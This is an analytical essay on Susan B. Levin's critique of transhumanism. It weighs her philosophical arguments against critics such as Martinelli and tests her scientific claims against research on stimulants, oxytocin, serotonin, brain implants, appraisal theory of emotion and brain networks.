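# Susan B. Levin's critique of transhumanist claims about the brain and mind

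## Levin's target and the structure of her argument

Susan B. Levin is a philosopher at Smith College who works on bioethics and ancient Greek philosophy. Her faculty page lists two books on Plato, one about his quarrel with the poets and one about his rivalry with medicine. In her later book, *Posthuman Bliss? The Failed Promise of Transhumanism* (2021), she argues that transhumanism, a present-day programme for remaking human beings, rests on poor philosophy and on outdated science, especially about the brain.

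Levin explained in the American Philosophical Association's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* that "enhancement" in bioethics covers athletes' performance-enhancing drugs, the stimulants that people without an attention disorder use to work better, and technologies that nobody has yet built. She focuses on radical enhancement, which raises a capacity beyond any human ceiling, rather than modest enhancement, which improves it within the human range. A pill that let an average student remember a lecture as well as the best student in the room would be modest, while a change that let someone hold a whole library in mind would be radical. Transhumanism, in Levin's use, is the view that humanity should develop the technologies to produce posthumans, beings whose capacities, above all cognition and lifespan, so exceed ours that they would no longer count as human. On her reading, transhumanists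 also think that no human life so far has really flourished, and that none can until we get past the limits of our biology.

In *The Less Visible Side of Transhumanism Is Dangerously Un-radical*, Levin (2024) uses the name "transhumanist" more narrowly than the movement does, since the movement applies it to many agendas. She counts writers as transhumanists, whatever they call themselves, if they advocate radical enhancement and see nothing troubling in ceasing to be human. She includes the philosophers Nick Bostrom, John Harris, Julian Savulescu and Mark Walker, along with Aubrey de Grey, who wants to use biotechnology to abolish ageing.

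The test is sensible, but it groups people who argue for different things. De Grey's case against ageing doesn't depend on a theory of altruism. Savulescu and his co-author Ingmar Persson want to strengthen altruism by biological means so that humanity does not destroy itself, and their argument doesn't depend on whether anyone should live for a thousand years. Transhumanists have no common creed, so a criticism of one of these authors may not apply to another. Levin (2024) grants part of this in *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better*, where she calls the movement increasingly diverse and cites two writers within it, Alcibiades Malapi-Nelson and Steve Fuller, who have doubts about endless life. Her statements about what "transhumanists" believe about the mind may likewise apply to only some of them.

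### Why she does not argue from bad outcomes

Much of the opposition to enhancement concerns what might go wrong once it is available. If the rich could buy greater intelligence for their children, for example, inequality would become biological. Levin thinks such objections matter but are limited. As she told Ebbets (2021) in *The Debate Over Transhumanism*, further research might resolve the dangers, and regulation and subsidies might resolve the injustice, in which case the moral objection might no longer apply. She also thinks that critics who argue over who will get the technology give their opponents an advantage by talking as if it were on its way.

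Levin would rather have the dispute earlier, over whether to commit large resources to pursuing posthumans at all. The same money could go to education or to clean air and water, which we know do people good. Starting the dispute there seems right, but outcomes still matter, because whether the spending would be a waste depends on how likely the research is to succeed and how good success would be. Levin disputes both that success is likely and that it would be good, using quite different arguments.

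Levin had not planned to say so much about the likelihood of success. She expected to do plenty of philosophy, because transhumanists tend to dismiss human values without arguing the point. As she wrote, their scientific claims began to strike her as cursory, and often as based on positions that specialists dispute or have abandoned. This stunned her because transhumanists advertise their loyalty to the latest science. In her interview with Ebbets, she said that they give genes too strong a causal role in complex traits such as intelligence, and that they picture the mind and brain as a set of compartments, so that a technician could boost one faculty and delete another.

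### Rational essentialism

Levin thinks the compartments rest on a view of human nature that she calls rational essentialism, which holds that reason makes us what we are. She finds a moderate form of this view in Aristotle and an extreme form in the transhumanists, whose first priority is to increase rational capacity as far as technology permits, raising the target each time technology improves. They think anger, grief and sadness should be eliminated, and Levin doubts that they could give a principled reason for sparing any non-rational faculty.

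Levin also argues that transhumanists prize too narrow a conception of reason. As she told the American Philosophical Association, they conflate reason with cognition, which they define as acquiring, processing and using information. This leaves out creativity and insight, though philosophy and scientific discovery depend on both.

The essentialist label fits awkwardly on people who mostly deny that humans have a fixed nature. Levin answers that they rely on such a nature without admitting it. Martinelli (2022), in *An Aristotelian Resistance Against Transhumanism*, a largely admiring review of the book, is not convinced. He accepts that transhumanism can be described as essentialist, but he asks whether the doctrine requires an essence or whether its best-known defenders merely happen to talk as if it did. A transhumanist could be a constructivist, someone who thinks that we can make and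 remake human nature, and perhaps moral truth with it. Martinelli adds that Levin often seems to be arguing against such people. When she says transhumanists believe that biological manipulation could strengthen our core moral dispositions, he takes her to be conceding that they think we can change the moral facts by changing ourselves.

Martinelli looks right about necessity, since the definition of radical enhancement does not include the claim that reason is our essence. Someone might want a vastly better memory because she enjoys remembering things, or centuries of life to hear more music, without holding any theory of human nature. If transhumanists defended enhancement on such grounds, Levin could no longer charge them with contradicting themselves. Her comparison with Aristotle would also be weaker, since it would no longer contrast a good version of one doctrine with a bad one. And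 her defence of the emotions would not apply at all to a constructivist who was happy to leave grief and anger alone.

Much of Levin's critique would survive, however. A person who wants to be rid of grief simply because it hurts still needs a technician to be able to remove it without damaging much else, and whether that is possible depends on how the brain works, whatever her motive. The constructivist must also still explain what the new capacities are for, because Levin's objection that an ability has no worth apart from the ends it serves does not rely on a claim about essences.

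Retreat would also make it harder to defend a duty to enhance. Savulescu calls anything short of maximal enhancement irrational, and several writers on Levin's list think we have a duty to enhance ourselves or our children. But if human nature is ours to make as we like, it is harder to tell someone who likes it as it is that she is mistaken. A transhumanist might base the duty on welfare instead. Martinelli points to a definition in Harris that could support this, on which a disability is any condition that a person has a strong rational preference not to be in. The duty would then depend on what people would rationally prefer, and many may prefer to stay human.

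### Two arguments, and how far each one reaches

Levin argues on scientific grounds that the transhumanists' premises are false or out of date. They cite present-day results, which she calls proofs of concept, as evidence that much larger interventions are feasible, and she replies that the results do not show this. She also argues on philosophical grounds that the project would fail even if the technology worked. According to the publisher's description of *Posthuman Bliss?*, her philosophical conclusions would stand even if science supported posthumanity, and she told Ebbets that for her the philosophical objections ultimately take precedence.

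The two arguments support different conclusions and can be refuted in different ways. If the drugs and brain studies that transhumanists cite prove little, then transhumanists have not yet shown that radical enhancement is possible, though someone may later show it by a route that neither side has thought of. An argument that posthuman life is not a rational goal would rule out the project for good, but it has to succeed as philosophy, because no laboratory finding could make up for a flaw in its reasoning.

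Levin does join the two in one place. She told Ebbets that utilitarians, who judge actions by the welfare they produce, usually tie our duties to what science and technology make available. Since science undercuts the transhumanist programme, she says, the programme cannot be the basis for a duty. This argument works well against a duty to use enhancements that do not exist, but it is weaker against a duty to look for them, since a utilitarian may think that research with a small chance of success is worth some money if the potential benefit is large enough.

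Other chapters of the book cover liberal democracy, transhumanism's resemblance to early Anglo-American eugenics, and virtue ethics as a better guide to living well.

Levin published her critique of the brain claims in the journal *Neuroethics* in 2016, in "Upgrading Discussions of Cognitive Enhancement", and later extended it to emotion, morality and genes in her book *Posthuman Bliss?*. In 2022 she made her case to general readers in *Slate*. The opening of that article, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, presents Elon Musk and his brain-implant company Neuralink as signs of the movement's influence. In the long extracts in BioEdge's *Transhumanism under the microscope*, she contends that neuroscientists have shifted their attention from single regions with fixed functions to networks spread across the brain. She also traces the transhumanists' errors about both brains and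 genes there to a belief that everything real consists of units of information.

Levin then turned to ageing and the wider culture in the 2024 paper on the "less visible side" of transhumanism and a 2025 essay, "The Urgency of Opposing Un-Radical Commitments". She now stresses that transhumanists share several attitudes with everybody else, including a horror of vulnerability and a growing perfectionism. Her other 2024 paper, on ageless existence, sets feasibility aside entirely and contains the fullest statement of her philosophical argument.

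### What Kant is supposed to show

The argument comes from Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*. Kant held that we can know things only as they appear to us, in space and time and under basic concepts such as cause and substance. Space, time and these concepts belong to how the human mind takes things in, and we cannot step outside them to check how things are in themselves. He used the word "noumenon" for what lies beyond them. Used negatively, the word only marks the limit of our understanding. Kant thought people go wrong when they use it positively, as though they had some grasp of what lies beyond that limit.

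In the book, Levin used Kant, along with recent criticism of the idea that we can know reality as it is in itself, to challenge the transhumanists' whole view of knowledge. In the 2024 paper, she applies Kant to a single case, a life without ageing. She argues that we can rationally call one kind of existence better than another only if we can grasp both. We understand our own existence only as something in time, and only in finite stretches, so we cannot grasp an ageless existence or be confident that it would be better. We also cannot be confident that it would be worse, and here Levin disagrees with Hans Jonas and Leon Kass, two critics of life extension who call mortality a blessing.

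Her evidence that transhumanists have reached the boundary comes mostly from Bostrom. In his "Letter from Utopia", a fictional posthuman recommends its way of life to humanity. The letter first claims that a soul needs more than seventy years to mature, which anyone can follow. It then claims that any death before the heat death of the universe is premature if the life is good. Levin thinks this second claim expresses no definite thought. Bostrom also compares becoming posthuman with growing up, or with a seed becoming a flower. But a tulip bulb already has the potential to become a tulip, whereas engineers would have to build the posthuman by changing us into something else. Levin cites against him his own remark elsewhere that sound decisions about the future need realistic pictures of it.

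Levin's argument about individual choices borrows from the philosopher L. A. Paul, who writes about "transformative experiences", which teach you something you could not have learned otherwise and change what you care about. Paul's best-known example is the choice to become a vampire. You cannot work out beforehand how much you would value being one, because you do not know what it is like or what you will want afterward. Levin thinks agelessness is an even harder case, because Paul's would-be vampire can at least ask friends who have already made the change.

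The argument is strongest against radically altered minds. If a posthuman did not think in our terms, then Kant's boundary lies where Levin puts it, and Bostrom's assurances carry little weight. The argument is less persuasive about bodies that do not age. An ageless person could still die in an accident, as Levin notes, and would at any time have lived a finite number of years. Levin also allows that ageless people would probably keep our cognitive apparatus unless somebody altered that as well. She finds an average life of ninety years perfectly conceivable, and it is hard to identify an age beyond ninety at which a life would stop being intelligible to us.

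Her best reply is that we cannot imagine removing ageing while leaving our ambitions and our attachments to other people unchanged, because these have developed around the knowledge that we will weaken and die. This is plausible, but it owes more to Martha Nussbaum, whom she also cites, than to Kant. It also gives a reason to doubt the comparison without showing that the comparison is impossible.

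García-Barranquero and Llorca Albareda (2024), in *An ageless body does not imply transhumanism*, target the same weakness in Levin's argument. They argue that a person with an ageless body need not be posthuman and would need no new sense of time, so we can discuss such a life rationally. They then separate biological ageing, the decay of the body, from chronological ageing, the accumulation of years, and attribute whatever is valuable in growing older to the second. They consider biological ageing simply bad, and say we may even need biotechnology to achieve what Nussbaum calls internal transcendence, the effort to become better within human limits, which is the ideal Levin herself recommends. Levin replied in the same issue of *Theoretical Medicine and Bioethics* and held to her conclusion. According to Smith College's *Professor Susan B. Levin Publishes New Research* (2025), she maintains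 in both pieces that the quest for agelessness is irrational and harmful to human flourishing.

Levin's critics seem to have the stronger argument about ageless bodies. But they make it by separating agelessness from transhumanism, and their defence of a human life without decay does not support someone who wants to stop being human. Levin can still tell that person that confidence is unwarranted. She cannot conclude from this that we should not try, because if we do not know whether a life would be better, we also do not know whether it would be worse. To reach that conclusion, she has to rely on her points about schools and clean water, and on the poor odds of success.

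## Stimulants, oxytocin and serotonin as proof that minds can be enhanced

Students without an attention disorder take Ritalin (methylphenidate) or Adderall (a mixture of amphetamine salts) to get through exams, and people without a sleep disorder take the narcolepsy drug modafinil to work longer. Levin writes for the American Philosophical Association that transhumanists regard it as established that such drugs improve cognition in healthy people. They also insist that far greater improvements will come if we invest enough in developing them. The drugs make this second claim easier to believe because they make cognition seem like something that can be increased by technical means.

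The inference requires both a drug that works and a reason to think its effect could keep growing. Sleeping eight hours instead of five makes most people think better, but nobody expects sixteen hours to make them cleverer, because sleep mostly restores what tiredness took away. Levin gives four reasons to doubt that stimulants are a better starting point than sleep. They strengthen some abilities at the expense of others, they help some people while hindering others, they can damage creativity, and any gains may come from motivation rather than cognition.

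### Small gains, and who gets them

Levin's example of a trade-off is Ritalin, which she says strengthens memory but disrupts control. Her point about who benefits concerns baseline-dependent effects, whose size or direction depends on how well a person performs without the drug. Suppose Ana scores 40 on a memory test without a drug and Ben scores 80, while on the drug Ana scores 50 and Ben 72. The average rises from 60 to 61, so a trial that reported only averages would show a slight benefit, even though the drug helped Ana and harmed Ben. The top score falls from 80 to 72. A drug like this narrows the gap in performance without taking anyone past the best that people can already do.

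The usual explanation is that stimulants raise dopamine and noradrenaline levels, and that people perform best when these are neither too low nor too high, so the drug moves Ana towards the best level and pushes Ben beyond it. But luck can produce a similar pattern. If Ben's 80 was partly luck, he would probably score lower next time whether he took the drug or a placebo, and Ana would probably score higher. Researchers who sort people by their placebo scores have to rule this out.

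Savulescu, whom Levin counts as a transhumanist, accepts much of this. In *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement*, Maslen, Faulmüller and Savulescu (2014) call the effects modest and say they tend to appear only on particular tasks, at particular doses and in some people. They cite evidence that methylphenidate improves cognitive control only in people who did worst on placebo. They also report that modafinil clearly helps people who are short of sleep, whereas studies of rested adults show a few gains, many null results and an occasional impairment. Savulescu is therefore a poor example of a transhumanist who treats cognitive enhancement by drugs as a settled fact, even if transhumanists in general do so.

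Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled 47 studies that compared a drug with placebo in healthy adults who were not sleep-deprived. Modafinil improved performance by 0.12 of a standard deviation overall and methylphenidate by 0.21, while d-amphetamine had no detectable effect. A gain of 0.21 would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 58th percentile. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019), which covers 19 placebo-controlled trials in rested adults, gives a similar figure for modafinil, 0.10.

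Some effects were larger than the averages. Methylphenidate improved recall by 0.43 and sustained attention by 0.42, enough that a student might well notice. It also improved inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a response, by 0.27, which counts against Levin's example of a trade-off if this is the kind of control she means. *Pills or Push-Ups?*, a 2015 review, cites an earlier meta-analysis that put methylphenidate's benefit as high as 1.4, but still concludes that drugs are no more effective than sleep, exercise or computer training.

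Methylphenidate does benefit healthy people, but Levin's objection to inferring radical enhancement from that benefit still holds. Radical enhancement would require gains of many standard deviations, and a gain of a fifth of one is not evidence that such gains will follow.

### Harder problems, creativity and effort

Most of these studies used short tests of a single ability, and doing better on one may not mean doing better at anything people care about. Shook, Galvagni and Giordano (2014), in *Cognitive enhancement kept within contexts*, compare the drugs with anabolic steroids, which build muscle but don't make anyone good at a sport without the right training.

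In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) used a task closer to everyday planning. They gave forty healthy volunteers knapsack problems, which involve choosing among items of different weights and values to pack as much value as possible without exceeding a weight limit. Each volunteer did this on separate days after taking methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or placebo. On the drugs, people spent longer and tried more moves but packed less value. Their chance of finding the best solution, about one in two, did not fall significantly.

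Bowman and colleagues also measured how much each person achieved for the effort spent. People who were above average on placebo tended to be below average on the drugs, and vice versa. Chance could explain scores moving towards the average, but it would not normally move them past it, so the drugs' effect seems to depend on how well a person performs without them. The researchers attribute the reversal to a more random search for solutions. The result supports Levin's case about as strongly as a single experiment could, though it comes from forty people and one kind of puzzle.

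In chess, the drugs do seem to help, at least when players have time. Emilian Mihailov and Savulescu use chess as their test case in *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* (2018), where they describe a "stark discrepancy" between expectations of the drugs and their effects. In a trial by Andreas Franke and colleagues (2017), 39 players took methylphenidate, modafinil, caffeine or placebo and played fifteen-minute games against a computer. All three substances made them think for longer, and they lost more games on time. The drugs made no difference to the results overall. But when Franke and colleagues left out the games lost on time, players did better on methylphenidate and modafinil than on placebo. The extra thinking seems to have helped here, unlike the extra effort on the knapsack problems.

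Modafinil also has a better record on difficult tests than Levin's argument suggests. *Modafinil for cognitive neuroenhancement in healthy non-sleep-deprived subjects* (2015), a systematic review, reports mixed results on simple tests but fairly consistent benefits for attention, learning and executive function (planning and self-control) on more complex ones. Bowman and colleagues' later result casts some doubt on that consistency but does not disprove it.

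The evidence on creativity is thinner. Singh (2022), in *Review of Posthuman Bliss?*, reports that Levin points to children with symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who show great creative potential. This may be a reason to hesitate before medicating such children, but it doesn't show that stimulants make healthy adults less creative. The 2015 modafinil review mentions only a few studies in which the drug impaired divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. In *Enhancement stimulants* (2013), Ilieva and Farah report that they found no effect on creativity, memory or executive function in their double-blind trial of Adderall, which was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect. This result gives transhumanists little support, since the drug produced no measurable enhancement.

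Levin's suggestion about motivation has gained support since she wrote. Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025) compared brain scans from a study of 11,875 American children aged 8 to 11, contrasting those who had taken a prescription stimulant that day with those who had not. The scans, taken while the children lay still, showed which brain regions rose and fell in activity together. Stimulant use was associated with differences in regions linked to arousal and reward, but not in the networks that neuroscientists associate with attention. The drugs also reversed the effects of sleeping less, both in the brain and in behaviour. The children had not been randomly assigned to take stimulants, so the researchers checked the brain findings by giving methylphenidate to five healthy adults and scanning each at length.

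On this account, a stimulant makes a person more awake and makes a dull task feel more worth doing. That can be valuable, since a student who stays at her desk for another two hours may write a better essay, whichever brain network is responsible. But persistence can add only so much, because someone who worked all day without letting up would still have a human memory and a human capacity for reasoning.

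However, Levin can't rely too heavily on the contrast between motivation and cognition, because she denies that we can alter our faculties separately. Shook and colleagues likewise hold that feeling is interwoven with the control of thought. If so, better motivation may be part of better thinking. Her point still works against transhumanists who separate the two and then credit the gain to cognition.

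### Oxytocin and trust

The case for moral enhancement by drugs has a similar structure. Persson and Savulescu hope to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. To support the idea that biology offers a way to do this, their chapter *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, in *Unfit for the Future* (2012), cites a study in which identical twins made similar choices about how to divide money and fraternal twins did not. The study does suggest that genes matter to fairness, but Levin's complaint about overrating genes applies here too, since the study doesn't show what to alter.

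Persson and Savulescu then turn to substances that people already take. Oxytocin is a hormone that helps with birth, breastfeeding and the bond between parent and child, and researchers can give it as a nasal spray. In a 2005 experiment by Michael Kosfeld and colleagues, one player, the investor, decided how much money to send to a stranger. The experimenters tripled the sum, and the stranger chose how much to send back. Of the 29 investors who inhaled oxytocin, 13 sent the maximum, compared with 6 of the 29 who inhaled a placebo.

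Levin objects that oxytocin strengthens the division between one's own group and everybody else. Persson and Savulescu themselves describe the experiments that show this. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues gave people dilemmas in which they could sacrifice one person to save several. People on oxytocin were more willing to sacrifice someone of a different race than someone of their own, while race made no significant difference to people on placebo. In a money game, oxytocin increased cooperation within groups but made people less cooperative with outsiders when this protected their own group. Such an effect would work against a programme meant to widen our concern to distant strangers and future generations.

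Persson and Savulescu concede the problem. They say that oxytocin would have to be paired with reasoning that undermines race and sex as grounds for treating people differently, but that it might still be an indispensable aid. If reasoning has to supply the impartiality, though, they need evidence that adding oxytocin achieves more than reasoning alone, and none of these experiments tested that.

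Carolyn Declerck and colleagues (2020) repeated the trust experiment in *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust*. They tested 677 people and found that oxytocin had no effect on trust under conditions like the original ones. The team included Ernst Fehr, who had worked on the first experiment. A later analysis of their data suggested that oxytocin might increase trust in people who trust little to begin with, when the players had no contact beforehand, but they said that this needed confirming.

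This weakens the proof of concept more directly than Levin's own objection does. It also makes her objection less certain, because the findings about favouring one's own group come from the same kind of experiment, in which people inhale a single dose and then make a few choices in a laboratory. If the spray doesn't reliably change trust, there is less reason to believe that it reliably makes people favour their own group.

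### Serotonin and justice

Serotonin is a chemical messenger that affects mood. Antidepressants called SSRIs slow its reabsorption in the brain, leaving more of it to act on other cells. Persson and Savulescu cite an experiment by Wai Tse and Alyson Bond in which people who had taken the SSRI citalopram divided a sum of money more fairly with another player. Levin thinks this is weak evidence about justice, which requires impartiality and not just generosity in a game.

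Molly Crockett and colleagues (2008) studied serotonin using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. The researchers lowered serotonin in some players by depriving them of tryptophan, which the body needs to make serotonin. These players rejected unfair offers more often than others did. The finding is better supported than the oxytocin result, since Crockett and colleagues reported in 2010 that raising serotonin with citalopram made people reject unfair offers less often.

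The serotonin finding is awkward for Persson and Savulescu, who say that the sense of justice shows itself mainly in tit-for-tat, returning good for good and bad for bad. Rejecting an insulting offer is a case of tit-for-tat, and serotonin seems to make people less inclined to do it. They recognise that SSRIs might make people easier to exploit, but add that the extra rejections at low serotonin could reflect irritability rather than a keener sense of fairness. On either reading, they lack good evidence that SSRIs strengthen the sense of justice.

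Levin also argues that too much serotonin is toxic, that the brain makes less of its own when a drug raises the level, and that withdrawal can cause anger and mood swings. Millions of people take SSRIs, so these problems don't rule out a modest dose for someone who needs it. They matter more for a plan that depends on increasing the effect, because if the brain adjusts to a drug, a larger dose may not produce a proportionately larger change.

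Her broader complaint is about what the experiments measure. Levin (2021), in *Susan B. Levin's "Posthuman Bliss?"*, a short post about page 99 of the book, says that Persson and Savulescu conflate two claims. Nobody doubts that drugs can affect behaviour, but the claim that they can improve character in the particular ways the programme needs is much stronger. Someone who accepts a bad offer may have become more forgiving or may have stopped caring. The choice looks the same in both cases, but only becoming more forgiving would be a moral improvement.

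She also quotes their promise to show that moral bioenhancement "is not just a theoretical possibility, but has been practised", which they don't keep. They admit in their chapter that moral bioenhancement worthy of the name is "practically impossible at present" and may remain so for too long to help. They are left with a case for research, which rests on how grave the dangers are rather than on any success so far.

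Persson and Savulescu's aim is also more modest than Levin's treatment suggests. They want to raise weakly motivated people to the level of those who are by nature most strongly motivated to act morally, which stays within the human range. Baseline dependence might even suit that aim, because a drug that made callous people kinder and left kind people unchanged would serve it, though the drug would be useless as evidence for posthumans.

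### Other methods and smaller steps

A transhumanist can accept all of this and reply that the drugs are bad tools. Doctors developed methylphenidate, modafinil and SSRIs to treat patients, so it would be surprising if any of them expanded a healthy mind. Better tools might succeed. Levin says in her post that humans are not constituted in such a way that transhumanists' manipulations could work, but studies of three stimulants, a hormone and an antidepressant can't establish that about every possible method.

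Small gains might also add up. Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, proposes that people adopt a moderate enhancement, let it become normal, and then let a later generation add another. After enough rounds, people would have abilities we would call radical, although no individual had changed radically. Brennan is answering the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who accepts moderate enhancement but warns that a radical change could cut people off from their earlier selves and values. To keep each person's change moderate, Brennan proposes starting some enhancements before birth or in early childhood.

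This may answer Agar, but it depends on there always being another moderate enhancement to add, and Brennan admits that reaching the goal is not guaranteed. The stimulant research gives some reason to doubt that there always will be. If a drug works by moving people towards a best level of dopamine, a second drug of the same kind will help less, and a third may do harm. The gains would accumulate only if someone found an intervention that raised the best level of performance itself, and none of these drugs appears to do that.

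Brain implants are a fairer test of the reply because they don't act on the whole brain, as a drug does. The *Slate* extract at the Center for Genetics and Society contrasts the trials Neuralink was planning in 2022 to help people with spinal-cord injuries with Musk's eventual goal of superhuman cognition. As of 2026, people with paralysis use Neuralink's implant to operate a computer by thought, and other research groups have used implants to turn attempted speech into words. Surgeons also implant electrodes deep in the brain to relieve Parkinson's disease, though Brennan notes that some recipients come to feel unlike themselves. Nobody has shown that an implant improves cognition in a healthy person.

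The devices for paralysis restore a connection that injury or disease has broken. They are very valuable to someone who can't use her hands, but a healthy person can already type, and an implant would give her an advantage only if it carried information faster than her fingers and eyes do. Even then, it might improve her connection to a computer without improving her thinking. Neuralink's head surgeon, Matthew MacDougall, is sceptical about reshaping the brain itself with electrodes. In an interview quoted in an opinion article at ArcaMax, he said he could not see them achieving "broad targetability" in our lifetimes, and he thought drugs such as psilocybin were more promising for making the brain adaptable.

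The transhumanist has better evidence in a study of memory. *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory* (Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with 25 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The researchers trained a computer to recognise the brain activity that came before a patient forgot a word, and to deliver a pulse when it detected that activity. The pulses increased the number of words patients recalled by about 15 per cent. This is evidence that electrodes can produce a real improvement in a cognitive ability.

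The implant result also resembles the stimulant findings in a way that weakens the transhumanist case. The pulses helped when a patient's memory was about to fail, which brought her bad moments closer to her good ones but didn't show that the good ones can improve. Researchers would need healthy volunteers to find out whether an implant can do more, and surgeons have little reason to operate on a healthy person for a gain of that size.

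## Raising cognition while removing negative emotion

People use stimulants and implants to add to the mind's abilities. Levin told the American Philosophical Association that transhumanists also want to remove our successors' capacity for negative emotion and mood. The *Slate* extract at the Center for Genetics and Society describes these successors as beings who can absorb unlimited information and who feel "no disquiet".

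Levin's description fits David Pearce better than Bostrom. Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, argues in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) that we should use biotechnology to abolish suffering and live with varying degrees of bliss instead. In "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up" (2008), Bostrom lists emotion among the capacities he wants to enhance, and defines it partly as the capacity to "respond with appropriate affect to life situations and other people", which presumably includes grief at a friend's funeral. Levin's objections apply more strongly to removing an emotion than to adjusting it.

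### The mind as a set of compartments

The proposal depends on a view of the mind that Levin attributes to transhumanists, in which the mind is divided into separate compartments. If anger had its own compartment, removing it would leave the rest of the mind working as well as before, and might even reduce distraction. Levin finds the same view in two psychological theories, and Martinelli names the writers she has in mind.

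The first is basic-emotion theory, which Levin associates with the psychologist Carroll Izard and the philosopher Paul Griffiths. On this view, a few emotions, such as fear and anger, are distinct kinds, each with its own brain machinery. Someone who steps on a snake freezes, widens her eyes and feels her heart race before she has worked out what she stepped on, as though the response were preset. But Griffiths applies this account only to such brief reactions and explains guilt and jealousy differently. Izard thought that most adult emotions combine a basic feeling with learned thoughts.

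Dual-process theory divides the mind into fast, emotional or intuitive processes and slow, reasoned ones. Joshua Greene and colleagues (2004) scanned people's brains while they considered dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding a group of hidden villagers. People who approved of such killings showed more activity in frontal areas that neuroscientists associate with reasoning and control. Greene took this as a sign that reason had overridden an emotional alarm, and one could easily infer that people would reason better if the alarm were quieter. Jonathan Haidt, whom Levin also counts as a dual-process theorist, offers transhumanists less support. In *The Righteous Mind* (2012), he says that contrasting emotion with cognition is like contrasting rain with weather, because emotions process information too.

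Levin prefers appraisal theory, which holds that emotions arise from a person's evaluation of what an event means for them. She relies on the version that the Geneva psychologist Klaus Scherer sets out in *Emotions are emergent processes* (2009).

### An insult, check by check

Suppose Nadia is presenting a report at work, and her colleague Tom announces that she copied it. According to Scherer, her brain evaluates the remark through a series of checks in a fixed order. *Evidence of emotion-antecedent appraisal checks in electroencephalography and facial electromyography* lists these as checks of the remark's relevance, its implications, her ability to cope and its fit with her norms. Penn State's *Cognitive Appraisal Theory* reproduces a table of the results that Scherer and two colleagues expect for each emotion, including hot anger.

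The remark is relevant because it is sudden and unexpected, and because Nadia cares about her reputation. Its implications are bad. Tom harmed her deliberately, and she needs to respond quickly. She can cope, since she has dated drafts of the report and her colleagues will listen to her. Tom has also broken a norm about how colleagues should treat each other. As the answers come in, her pulse, expression and urge to hit back change, which affects the later checks. Together they make up her anger.

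A different answer would produce a different emotion. If Tom could end her contract and she had no means of defending herself, the table predicts fear. If she had copied the report, the cause would be her own conduct, and she would be more likely to feel shame or guilt. She may also revise an answer after a few seconds, for example if she learns that Tom had confused her report with someone else's. Scherer (2022), in *Theory convergence in emotion science is timely and realistic*, gives the example of someone who suffers a loss and is ready to lash out until they remember that their own blunder caused it.

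Nadia need not do any of this deliberately. Scherer told Scarantino (2015), in *The Component Process Model of Emotion, and the Power of Coincidences*, that simple brain circuits can carry out some checks, which is how infants and animals can have emotions. He also said that recordings of the brain's electrical activity show people processing novelty, pleasantness, consequences for their goals and their own power, in that order, within 600 to 800 milliseconds.

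Evidence from outside the laboratory links anger to judgements of unfairness. Mikula, Scherer and Athenstaedt asked 2,921 students in 37 countries to describe occasions when they had felt various emotions. The students judged the events that had angered them to be "very unfair" more often than the events behind any other emotion. This doesn't show whether the judgement or the anger came first, since an angry person may look for an injustice. Scarantino also raised with Scherer the possibility that such reports may reveal only what people mean by the word "anger".

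### What would go with the anger

A technician who wanted to stop Nadia from ever feeling angry could intervene at two points. One is her evaluation of Tom's conduct. If she never noticed that he had acted on purpose, or never thought it unfair, she would not be angry, but she would also be wrong about what had happened. Levin's objection is decisive here, because the technician could remove the anger only by also removing a true judgement.

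The technician could instead leave the evaluation alone and damp the response: the racing heart, the heat and the urge to retaliate. Musicians already do something similar when they take beta-blockers to steady their hands before a concert, and they remain aware of the audience. Nadia might recognise the insult as clearly as before and answer it more effectively. In Scherer's model, the body's reactions feed back into later evaluations, so damping them would have some effect on her thinking, but the model doesn't imply that the effect would be large or harmful.

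Pearce's proposal takes the second route. He wants to remove the unpleasantness of bad feelings but keep their informational role, so that a person would learn of a threat or loss through a dip in her happiness. Appraisal theory alone isn't enough to refute this, so we also need evidence about people who keep their intelligence but lose a negative emotion.

A woman known as S.M. comes close to having lost a negative emotion without losing cognitive ability. A rare disease destroyed her amygdala, a structure deep in each side of the brain, but left her intelligence in the normal range. Justin Feinstein and colleagues (2011) took her to a haunted house and a shop full of snakes and spiders, and showed her frightening films. She felt almost no fear, though she did feel other emotions. This favours the compartment view, since one emotion had largely gone while the others remained. But S.M. had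 also repeatedly walked into danger, and had been held at knifepoint and at gunpoint. Ralph Adolphs and colleagues (1998) found that this kind of damage had impaired three people's judgement of strangers, an area where fear is useful. The three judged strangers' faces to be more trustworthy than other people did, particularly the faces that others trusted least.

In 2013, Feinstein and colleagues had S.M. and two other patients with the same amygdala damage inhale air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation. All three panicked, so the brain evidently has more than one way of producing fear. Disabling the amygdala would remove the fear that keeps people away from muggers but leave the terror of suffocation.

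S.M. lost brain tissue, and a subtler intervention might do less harm. Her case still supports Levin better than the theory does, because a judgement went wrong after an emotion disappeared.

### Regions, hubs and networks

In the extracts at BioEdge, Levin says that individual brain regions are "pluripotent", meaning that they have several roles, that attention, memory and creativity each engage many regions, and that some regions act as hubs. Hubs connect to many other regions, so a disturbance in one spreads widely. She also told the American Philosophical Association that a person's emotional state affects every area of the brain, and quoted research suggesting that emotion and cognitive control are integrated and at times work "in harmony".

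In *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* (2015), Tor Wager and colleagues found that no emotion belonged to a single brain region. They combined data from 148 brain-imaging studies, with 2,159 participants in total, and trained a statistical model to identify from the pattern of brain activity whether a study concerned fear, anger, disgust, sadness or happiness. The model was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, but the patterns stretched across many networks.

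The result partly supports both sides. Emotions differ in the brain enough for a computer to tell them apart, as a basic-emotion theorist would expect, but they don't seem to have dedicated regions. However, each point in a brain scan averages over a very large number of cells, so a scan would miss any cells that serve only anger if they lay among others that do something else.

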